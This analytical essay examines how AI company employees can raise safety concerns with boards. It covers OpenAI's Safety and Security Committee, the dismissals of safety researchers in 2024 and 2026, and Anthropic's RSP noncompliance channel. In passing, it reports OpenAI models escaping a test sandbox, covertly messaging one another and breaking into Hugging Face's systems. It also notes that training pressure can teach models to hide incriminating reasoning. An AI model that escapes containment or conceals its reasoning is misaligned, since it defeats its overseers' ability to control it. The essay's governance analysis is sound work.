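OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. OpenAI (2024) named Bret Taylor as chair and Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman as the other members. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. The committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board. Because Altman was a member, anyone who took a concern to the committee would have been telling the chief executive.

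Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair later that year, and Altman left the committee. The committee's current powers come partly from a board resolution of 15 September 2024 and partly from promises OpenAI made in October 2025, when it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to block its restructuring. The restructuring put OpenAI's commercial business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them.

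Paragraphs 8 to 11 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contain OpenAI's promises to California about the committee. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC was to give it "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The PBC's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission on such matters, so they may not weigh what a delay would cost stockholders. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The researcher with the shallow biological tests would therefore only have to persuade the committee that the model should wait, without proving that it had crossed a threshold.

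The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same commitments. OpenAI must also tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

### What the committee can find out

Kolter, the committee's chair, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's. Under paragraph 10, the chair may still attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees. The chair also receives everything regularly sent to the PBC's directors, plus anything else they get about safety and security. This access is broad, but most of what directors receive comes from management. An observer at the board meeting where Altman and Brockman left out the India tests would have learned only what the directors did.

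Paragraph 13 could help more, because it requires the PBC to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to the PBC's employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. A committee member could cite this paragraph when asking an evaluation team what it really thought of its tests, and would have less need for the secrecy that surrounded the directors' conversations with Murati.

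The nonprofit may request access to employees, but nothing in paragraphs 8 to 16 entitles an employee to request access to the committee, so a director has to suspect a problem before calling anyone in.

The other paragraphs offer one indirect route. Paragraph 16 requires the PBC to have an Audit & Risk Committee made up only of independent directors, presumably the body that now hears about serious misconduct. Kolter, as the safety committee's chair, may attend its meetings, so he could be present when a deliberate breach of safety policy came up, but only if Compliance had sent the case there.

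### Other possible channels

Neither Delaware's list of commitments nor either version of the *Raising Concerns Policy* includes a direct route to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The 2026 policy describes the SSC as a committee "of the Company's Board of Directors", although OpenAI had agreed with California eleven weeks earlier that the committee would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI defines "the Company" broadly enough for this to be harmless, but a member of staff who wanted to bypass the business's management could easily conclude that the SSC was part of the business.

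OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses unexpected or concerning model behavior. On the same day, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was rolling out a new process for reporting safety issues internally. The new process should suit a researcher who catches a model misbehaving, but it is less obviously useful to one with a complaint about a manager's decision.

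In October 2026, three dismissed safety researchers addressed a letter to OpenAI's SSC, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni treat all three bodies as responsible for overseeing safety. The council's membership and powers remain unclear. Neither the *Raising Concerns Policy* nor the California memorandum mentions it, so an employee who relied on those texts would not know it existed.

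### The committee at work

Kolter said in an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025) that the committee's remit covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues" raised by widely used AI, not only existential dangers. On this reading, a researcher worried about a chatbot's effect on users' mental health would have as good a claim to the committee's attention as one worried about weapons.

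The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony at the *Musk v. Altman* trial. He said that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had delayed a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring promises, found this encouraging but pointed out that the public does not know which models the committee delayed or why. The public also does not know whether a concern from staff prompted any of the delays, which would be the most useful information for an employee deciding whether to speak up.

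Accounts differ on who decides on a release. Stokel-Walker writes that under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he designates decides after the Safety Advisory Group makes its recommendation. Syzov (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, writes that the committee has the final say. Both can be right if the chief executive decides first and the committee can overrule him. Neither the contract that would settle the matter nor the board resolution of September 2024 is public. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said it is hard to judge how well such companies are governed because the law requires them to disclose so little.

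Not For Private Gain's main worry is that the committee lacks the capacity to oversee the PBC. All its members are part-time directors, and the group found no public sign that the nonprofit had anyone on its staff to help them with oversight, although it had hired people to give away money. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so this may sound more dismissive than he intended. But without their own staff, committee members who receive a technical warning have to ask the PBC's experts whether it is sound, and those experts may include the people the warning is about.

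An incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 tested this arrangement. OpenAI said its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI had noticed as early as May that agents meant to be isolated were exchanging messages. On 27 June staff connected suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

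OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier signs. Syzov reported that Kolter had not commented on that summer's incidents by early September, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about Kolter's view of its approach to safety. A direct reporting route might not have prevented the break-in. By Not For Private Gain's own account, the people who saw the messages in May did not understand them, and employees do not write to directors about things that seem unimportant. A committee whose own technical staff routinely read incident logs might have had a better chance of preventing the break-in.

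### Paul Christiano's appointment

Until September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the PBC's board. The other directors had duties to both organizations, and Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The overlap also weakens paragraph 13, since the nonprofit's board settles any dispute over access to employees. OpenAI had promised both attorneys general a second nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain complained that the company had not yet named one, and that the two directors it added in July had joined both boards.

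The OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the Safety and Security Committee, with a non-voting observer's seat on the PBC's board. This filled the place more than a month before the deadline. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

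In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

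The appointment changes who hears staff concerns more than how staff can raise them. Christiano can judge an evaluation for himself, which partly makes up for the missing experts. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers may know him or his work well enough to write to him directly. But neither he nor the Foundation announced an address for such messages or a rule for handling them, and an employee who has never met him still has to start with Compliance.

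## OpenAI dismissals in 2024 and 2026 and staff contact with directors

In April 2024, and again around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information. Each time, one of the dismissed researchers said he had also been in contact with board members. These researchers had also shared work with people outside the company, so it is hard to tell which contacts led to their dismissal. This matters to an employee considering writing to a director, because a company that wanted to punish someone for such a letter would probably not give it as the reason.

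### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written a memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models or research secrets. He shared it with some colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly found it helpful. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, who pressed management about security. According to Aschenbrenner, management was very unhappy about this, and human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board.

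OpenAI published its first policy on raising concerns six months after dismissing him, so he had no written procedure to follow or to cite in his defence.

The press first reported Aschenbrenner's dismissal as a firing over alleged leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which relied on reporting by The Information, named the other researcher as Pavel Izmailov and described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

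By Aschenbrenner's account, his leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comments about six months earlier, after removing what he thought was sensitive. When he asked what in it was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him the security memo was the reason this was "a firing and not a warning", a remark Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn*.

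Mowshowitz concluded that, if all this was true, OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner in retaliation for whistleblowing and had an active policy of hiding important information from its board. The first conclusion follows fairly directly from the remark about the memo, but one warning about one memo is not enough to establish a policy. Even without a policy, colleagues who heard about the warning would have become more careful about writing to directors.

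Mowshowitz had seen no denial from OpenAI when he wrote, but in July 2024 the company told *The New York Times* that it appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they had not led to his departure. It also said it had dealt with the security incident and told the board about it before he joined. This is hard to reconcile with his account, in which the incident came after the memo, unless he and the company meant different incidents. If directors already knew about the incident, they may have learned less from the memo than he thought, though they could still have learned that someone inside the company considered the security inadequate.

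Neither account has much independent support. Aschenbrenner had just lost his job and had reason to think the worst of how it happened, although he conceded in the interview that he could have been more diplomatic. OpenAI's statement covered why he left but not the warning from human resources, which is the most relevant part of his account here. An official warning for writing to the board would be serious even if OpenAI later dismissed him for something else.

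Even by Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI both objected to the document he had sent outside the company and treated his earlier memo as a reason to punish him more severely. Izmailov's case might help separate these two grounds, but very little about it is public. If OpenAI dismissed him for a comparable leak and he had never contacted a director, it would seem more likely that the leak alone was enough for Aschenbrenner's dismissal.

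### Three researchers in October 2026

On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped to investigate that summer's Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said that day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

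On 8 October the three published their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, and each posted a short explanation on X.

Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. OpenAI had brought METR in to examine the incident. He wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI gave no details of what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues said that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and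 that he had made every effort to follow them as they stood.

Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email and did not involve evaluators. She wrote that the company had given her the access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but they didn't. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. By her account, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

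Only Balesni mentions directors. He was working on an agreement between AI companies to preserve "monitorability", the ability to check what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. According to the letter, he did this "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", and understood that senior people supported it. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He wrote on X that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

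Balesni mentions the directors to show that his work had support from above, and does not say that OpenAI dismissed him for talking to them. If he is right, some directors know first-hand what he was doing and could say whether it was part of his job. Their support for the project would not settle that question, though, because a director can favour an agreement between companies without approving every document that a researcher sends to another organisation.

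The letter also refers to rumours at OpenAI, including "allegations about a shared board-level memo". The three wrote that the company had never raised this with them, so they couldn't respond to what they believed was a mistaken assumption. They didn't say what the memo was or who had supposedly shared it with whom. The rumour could mean that somebody passed a confidential board paper to an outsider, which most companies would treat as a serious breach, or that somebody sent a memo to the board, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner did. Without knowing which, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether contact with directors contributed to these dismissals.

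OpenAI replied on 9 October, saying on X that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini but did not connect this with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

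If OpenAI is right about repeated violations, the three have given the public an incomplete account, possibly because nobody told them the whole case against them. Companies rarely publish the evidence behind a dismissal, for legal reasons and out of fairness to the people concerned, so OpenAI's silence about the details is not suspicious in itself. Not giving the researchers those details is harder to excuse. Someone who knows the exact accusation can dispute or admit it, and colleagues can work out what to avoid. The three wrote that if conduct that was normal in September was grounds for dismissal in October, everyone at OpenAI would be guessing what was allowed.

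Commentators soon linked the dismissals to OpenAI's promises about outside scrutiny. On 12 September Sam Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah objected in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for sharing it. Koch and Scorah campaign for whistleblowers, and their complaint depends on what the researchers shared, which they don't know either. OpenAI could welcome evaluators and still decide what they see without contradicting itself, but it would then need to tell the staff who deal with evaluators what it has decided.

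### A letter to three overseers

The three seem to have sent the letter by email, since it refers to "every person on this email thread". They therefore reached the Safety and Security Committee without first going through Compliance. They had already lost their jobs and no longer had to worry about their managers' reaction.

The three had at least one reader who could judge the technical points, because Christiano had joined the committee a month earlier. They warned that the monitorability of the most advanced models was getting worse, and asked OpenAI not to go ahead with developments that would reduce it further. They also wanted the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, and to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations.

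The researchers wrote to three bodies responsible for overseeing safety, none of which appears to have answered in public. The public reply came from the management they were complaining about. The company said it agreed with the recommendations, and it gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader said the same and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

The overseers may have replied privately. Directors usually avoid commenting on individual cases, especially when a lawsuit is possible, and the three had not asked for their jobs back or for an inquiry into their dismissals. If they had asked the committee to review the evidence, its silence would be more significant. But their complaint was partly that remaining staff had become afraid to speak, and those staff could not have seen a private reply. The committee could have said in a short public statement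 that it had read the letter and that employees could write to it, without disclosing anything about the dismissals.

### Staff pressure on Greg Brockman

In the same week, at the end of September, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was withdrawing his support for Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise unlimited sums to influence US elections). Staff had openly objected to his support for the group, to which he and his wife had promised $50 million. It campaigns against candidates who want stricter regulation of AI, according to Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million and that the affair had been "so much of a distraction", as Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

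In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, a Semafor report based on internal Slack messages, Lovely (2026) credits staff with Brockman's reversal. Jason Kwon, by then the company's chief strategy officer, had given employees a preview of a blog post on AI policy and politics on 1 June, four months before the reversal became public. Yildirim attributes the reversal more generally to an intense backlash. Brockman was also facing criticism from outside the company, so employees probably weren't the only cause, but he chose to explain himself to them.

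Staff objections kept $25 million from Leading the Future but came too late to affect the first $25 million. Brockman's change of mind became public only about a month before the midterm elections, after the group had already spent tens of millions of dollars. He was also deciding what to do with his own money. The staff did not change a launch date or a safety test, and nothing in the reports suggests that a director took part.

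OpenAI's written procedures would have helped little here. A legal donation by an executive is neither misconduct nor a product problem, so Compliance would have had no obvious reason to take it up. Open protest suited the dispute because everyone already knew the facts, so nobody had to reveal a secret to object. A large group of objectors is also harder to punish than one. The same was true in July, when, by Korbak and colleagues' count, 394 OpenAI employees signed an open letter about slowing down the most advanced AI development.

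A researcher who thinks that a test for biological weapon risks was too shallow is in a different position, because only a few people may know about the test, and describing its gaps on a company-wide Slack channel could be a security breach. Even internal protests can reach the press, as the Slack messages in Lovely's article did. For a concern like this, a private message to a director is safer for the company than an open campaign, if the researcher can send it without being punished.

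### Telling a director, an evaluator or a reporter

The arguments over these dismissals conflate giving information to a company director, to an outside safety organisation and to the press, although these acts carry different risks and the law protects them to different degrees. Early reports in 2024 used the word "leak" for what Aschenbrenner describes as asking three researchers for comments. In 2026 OpenAI used the phrase "handling sensitive information", which could cover sending an unauthorised message to METR, tipping off a journalist or looking at an executive's inbox.

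Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, explained the general legal position before the three had published their side. California law protects employees from dismissal for whistleblowing to the government, to law enforcement or inside their own company, but not to private third parties or the press. Bullock knew of no law that covered disclosures to outside safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He added that this did not make OpenAI's decision right, and that he would withhold judgment until more was known.

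Telling a director should therefore be safer than telling someone outside the company, because a director is part of the company, has a duty to protect the information and needs it for their work. The protection still depends on what the report is about. OpenAI's structure also complicates matters, because the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit while the researchers work for the PBC. It would be perverse to treat a letter to the committee as external, but a written rule confirming that it is internal would protect employees better than having to argue the point.

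Whether an employee may share information with an evaluator depends almost entirely on permission. Korbak's job included talking to METR up to some limit, and he and OpenAI seem to disagree about where that limit was. The company has good reason to set one, since a well-meaning researcher could share details that would help a competitor or a hacker. But safety work also depends on such contacts. OpenAI had given METR and another group, Redwood Research, only six days to look into the Hugging Face incident, so a technical contact would have to decide quickly what to send.

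On 1 September The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model, and the three denied being its source. They said they did not know who was, and that the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Their denial is plausible, since such publicity could easily make rival companies more guarded, but outsiders cannot check it. If OpenAI had good evidence that one of them was the source, it could dismiss that person for that without raising any question about contact with the board.

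Cases are harder to judge when someone has told a director and may also have broken a company rule. Safety researchers often talk to outsiders, so a company that searches the files of one who has annoyed management will often find a document that was shared without clear approval. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI found such a document when it searched his files. The violation may be real, and the company may be entitled to act on it, but it might not have searched his files if he hadn't raised concerns.

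One way to test such a dismissal is to ask whether the company would have dismissed another employee who shared the same document but had never approached the board. If Aschenbrenner's account of his firing is accurate, OpenAI indicated that it would not have, since it told him that without the memo he would have received a warning. There is no comparable evidence for Balesni. He reports that he was dismissed for contact with outside organisations, and only an unexplained rumour about a memo links his dismissal to the board.

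It would be reasonable for an independent director to look at the evidence before OpenAI dismisses someone who has recently raised a concern with the board, and to ask how the company has treated similar violations by others. OpenAI's published policy does not provide for this. A rule against dismissing anyone who has written to a director would go too far, because someone who had leaked something could then email a board member to protect their job.

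Directors could still ask questions after a dismissal, but the nonprofit's right of access to employees no longer covers the person dismissed. A committee member can telephone a former researcher, who will have to describe from memory the messages and documents that the company still holds.

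## Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its safety policy

Anthropic has a channel specifically for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the voluntary framework it uses to manage catastrophic risks from its models. A separate document, the RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy, sets out the channel's rules. The channel is much narrower than OpenAI's, which takes everything from financial misconduct to worries about a launch. But Anthropic promises to update its directors regularly on the reports it receives, whereas OpenAI's Compliance team decides whether to pass safety concerns to directors.

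By default, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member who implements the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In December 2025 the RSO was Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

### From a question to an investigation

Suppose the researcher who thinks the biological weapon tests are too shallow works at Anthropic. Under the February 2026 version of the reporting policy, the researcher can start by asking informally whether a rushed test would breach the RSP. This suits someone who is unsure, but an informal question does not trigger an investigation, so a researcher who mistook it for a report could wait a long time before realizing that they still needed to file one.

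Staff can file a formal report by email or through an anonymous hotline, which in December 2025 ran on software from an outside firm, NAVEX. An Anthropic employee described an earlier version in an online discussion in 2024. Its link was public, so staff could use it from a home computer or after leaving the company. Each reporter received a password for logging back in to add information and exchange messages about the case. The employee had forgotten the link's name and had to search for it, then set up a few alternative names to help colleagues find it.

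Anthropic's Integrity and Compliance team triages reports, and the Responsible Scaling Officer or another named leader investigates them. Section 4 of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, commits the company to investigate promptly, correct any confirmed breach and document its findings. It sets no deadline in days, so a researcher who reports a breach ten days before a launch cannot tell whether the company will investigate before the launch.

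Directors get a quarterly update on reports of possible breaches, including those that management found unsubstantiated. They also get prompt notice of any report that the company decides is substantiated and involves "a material safety risk". Anthropic can choose whether to announce such a case publicly.

The quarterly update rightly includes unsubstantiated reports, because otherwise an investigator could keep a complaint from the board by rejecting it. But the update is a management summary, and it may arrive late. If the RSO concluded that the biological tests were adequate, the directors might first hear of the complaint almost three months later, long after the model went on sale. They would hear sooner only if the people whose judgment the researcher was challenging agreed with the researcher.

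### Three versions in eight months

Anthropic first published the reporting policy in December 2025. AIWI pointed out that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, did so without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. Under that version, reports went to the RSO, and reports about the RSO went to Anthropic's president. The company also promised to check its compliance with the policy through monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI called this promising, though it had no details of what Anthropic would measure.

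The February 2026 version added reporting channels and the informal route. Anthropic gave it to staff that month and published it on 24 March. The company had also just rewritten the RSP and wanted the two documents to match.

Section 4 of the July RSP requires that staff have a choice of recipients, including the RSO and "at least one executive who does not report to the RSO". This improves on the earlier default, which sent every report to one person unless it was about him. A researcher whose manager works for the RSO can now report to someone outside that chain. However, both named recipients are still managers, and the executive could be the chief executive.

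Anthropic has changed its RSP web page at least once since July. ConductAtlas' *Self-Reported RSP Compliance Gaps* (2026), a record from a service that tracks companies' published terms, shows that the page captured on 21 October was dated 14 August 2026. It is unclear whether the August changes affected the reporting rules.

### Reports about the officer who receives them

The RSO receives complaints but, according to section 4, also approves decisions to develop or release models, oversees the resources for carrying out the RSP and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". So if the researcher reports that a launch went ahead on weak evidence, the RSO may be asked to investigate a decision they approved, using their own interpretation of the policy.

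If a report "concerns the conduct of the RSO", at least one recipient must be a member of the board. No other rule in section 4 guarantees that an employee's report will reach a director before anyone has investigated it. It can be hard to tell when the rule applies. A report that the RSO lied to colleagues is plainly about the RSO's conduct, but a report that the biological tests were too shallow might be about the testing team, or about the RSO for approving the result. Section 4 does not specify who decides, so a careful reporter would name the RSO explicitly.

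The rule also doesn't require the director to be independent. Two of Anthropic's seven directors are executives: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. The December 2025 policy sent reports about the RSO to the president. Because she is a director, that policy would already have satisfied the July wording.

This weakness had come up in the 2024 online discussion. The employee explained that someone who didn't trust the RSO could escalate to the board, where Daniela Amodei, the company's president, was responsible for such reports. An outsider replied that they would want a director other than either Amodei, in case the concern was about the chief executive. The employee conceded that contacting her about her brother might be uncomfortable, but expected her to handle it well. The employee said they would have emailed another director in that situation,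 and offered to suggest adding this as an option. More than a year later, the published policy still named the president.

The employee had reasonable grounds for being relaxed. They expected either of the Amodeis to give criticism a fair hearing, and said they would raise a concern about the RSP in whichever Slack channel seemed best. If most people at Anthropic share that trust, the formal rule will rarely matter. But a rule about complaints against senior people is meant for employees who have lost that trust, and they are unlikely to say so on Slack.

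A complaint about the RSO will often involve the chief executive too, because under the RSP they jointly decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If the board member who received the complaint were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, he would be reviewing his own decision. Section 4 contains no equivalent rule for reports about him. Anthropic could fix most of this by naming one of its five non-executive directors as the recipient and extending the rule to the chief executive.

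### What counts as a breach

The channel covers only breaches of what Anthropic has committed to do, and in February 2026 the company made fewer of its commitments binding. It had previously committed to safeguards that would keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Under the third version of the RSP, the most demanding safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, but describes its contents as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

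That leaves an employee with less to report, because a safeguard that was required in 2025 might now be only recommended. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that because the company can change the policy at any time, "the central principle is trust". He expected Anthropic mostly to do what it believed was right, but saw little in the document that would force it to.

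Several firm commitments remain. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report, its assessment of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk competitors already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it must delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. An employee who saw the company break one of these commitments would have a clear breach to report.

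The researcher with the shallow tests would have a weaker case for a breach, because Anthropic says it will put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and people could reasonably disagree about whether ten days of testing is significant. The informal route might be most useful here. At OpenAI, the researcher would not need to show a breach to get a review.

Real breaches can also be very small. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several, including a round of evaluations finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It judged that they posed minimal risk. Under today's rules, a report about the late evaluations would presumably appear only in a quarterly update. The weak testing techniques are more worrying, since a test that fails to draw out a dangerous ability makes a model look safer than it is. Directors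 would hear about such a problem promptly only if management thought the risk was material.

### Concerns outside the policy

AIWI called the document a "partial" whistleblowing policy because it does not cover misconduct unrelated to the RSP or breaches of the law in general. Anthropic told readers that other internal policies cover those, but it had not published them by December 2025, so outsiders could not see who receives a report of fraud or harassment, or whether any such report reaches a director. AIWI was also unsure how the policies fitted together and how far the published one protected contractors and research partners.

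In July 2026, Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a public summary of its safety practices, listed three channels for safety concerns. One is an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, and another is a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. The third, for reporting violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), is the only one Anthropic describes as anonymous. A researcher with a safety concern that doesn't involve an RSP violation would probably have to use the forum and give their name.

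Anthropic has a second safety framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet California's SB 53 and other legal requirements. It covers some dangers that the RSP's thresholds do not, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. Someone who discovers that Anthropic skipped a cyberattack test may therefore have found a breach of the legally required framework but not of the voluntary RSP. That could well be the more serious kind of breach, yet the published reporting policy is about the RSP. Employees shouldn't have to work out which framework the company has violated before they know where to send a report. A single intake point for both would solve the problem, and the unpublished policies may already provide one.

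### One figure on use of the channel

The only public figure on the number of breaches reported comes from METR, an AI evaluator. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to review its report on sabotage risk, the danger that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy "related to sabotage risks or mitigations".

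The figure of zero covers only one subject, so it doesn't show how many reports Anthropic had received about biological weapons, security or anything else. AIWI said Anthropic had provided the figure informally, and urged the company to publish figures regularly, along with the share of reports that were anonymous and the rate of retaliation.

The same review gives a reason not to infer too much from the zero. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including one about whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of what it writes. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nobody seems to have hidden anything, and perhaps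 nobody inside the company had noticed the mistake. But it mattered to the safety argument, and the reporting channel had produced nothing about it when an outsider's follow-up question brought it to light.

METR also wanted to hear from employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check, but the method is good because it lets employees contradict the company's account by answering a question, which takes less nerve than filing a complaint.

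Anthropic has also committed to pay for an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the RSP's main procedures. The reviewer could check whether the quarterly updates reached the board and whether they matched the reports in the system. Section 4 limits the review to procedure, so the review would not establish whether an investigator had reached the right answer about a test.

### Two hundred readers of the unredacted Risk Report

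Anthropic removes some material from a Risk Report before publishing it, for instance to protect trade secrets or to avoid helping someone who wants to do harm. These reasons are legitimate, but a company could also cite them when removing embarrassing material. Outsiders cannot tell the difference because they don't know what was removed.

Section 4 addresses this by requiring Anthropic to share the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular security clearance. Any of the 200 can compare the unredacted report with the public version. For example, someone who worked on the biological tests can check whether the report describes them fairly and whether the public version omits a caveat that would change a reader's mind.

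An employee's objection to redactions in a public report can lead to an outside review. Anthropic counts a report as "significantly redacted" if an outside safety researcher would need the missing information to assess the overall risk. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each make that judgment. If the report also covers a model that crosses the RSP's threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic must get an outside review. An employee who failed to persuade the RSO could therefore still succeed with the board or the trust, if the objection reached them. Anthropic notes in the RSP that employees with the unredacted report will be in a position to raise concerns, but does not say to whom.

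Wide circulation also protects the person who objects, because a complaint about a document that 200 people have read doesn't reveal who made it. In the 2024 discussion, the Anthropic employee acknowledged that when only one person could have written a report, the company could do little beyond promising not to retaliate. In the case of the researcher with the shallow tests, the number of people who knew about them might grow from four to a couple of hundred once the Risk Report came out.

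Timing limits the usefulness of Anthropic's promise to share unredacted Risk Reports with 200 people. Risk Reports do not accompany each release, and the promise does not cover the separate risk analysis that Anthropic must publish when it launches a significantly more capable model. Ten days before a launch, those 200 people may have nothing to compare.

Staff can also object to a report while Anthropic is drafting it. The RSP requires the company to seek "comprehensive internal feedback" on weaknesses in a draft. The chief executive and the RSO receive this feedback with the report, and after approving the report they must send both to the board and the trust. For the 2025 sabotage report, Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote its own review, which METR also saw. An employee could therefore reach the directors through this feedback without accusing anyone of a breach, though two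 executives would see the criticism first and directors normally receive it after the decision. A director who read the feedback would still learn what staff had objected to, in more detail than a count of complaints would give.

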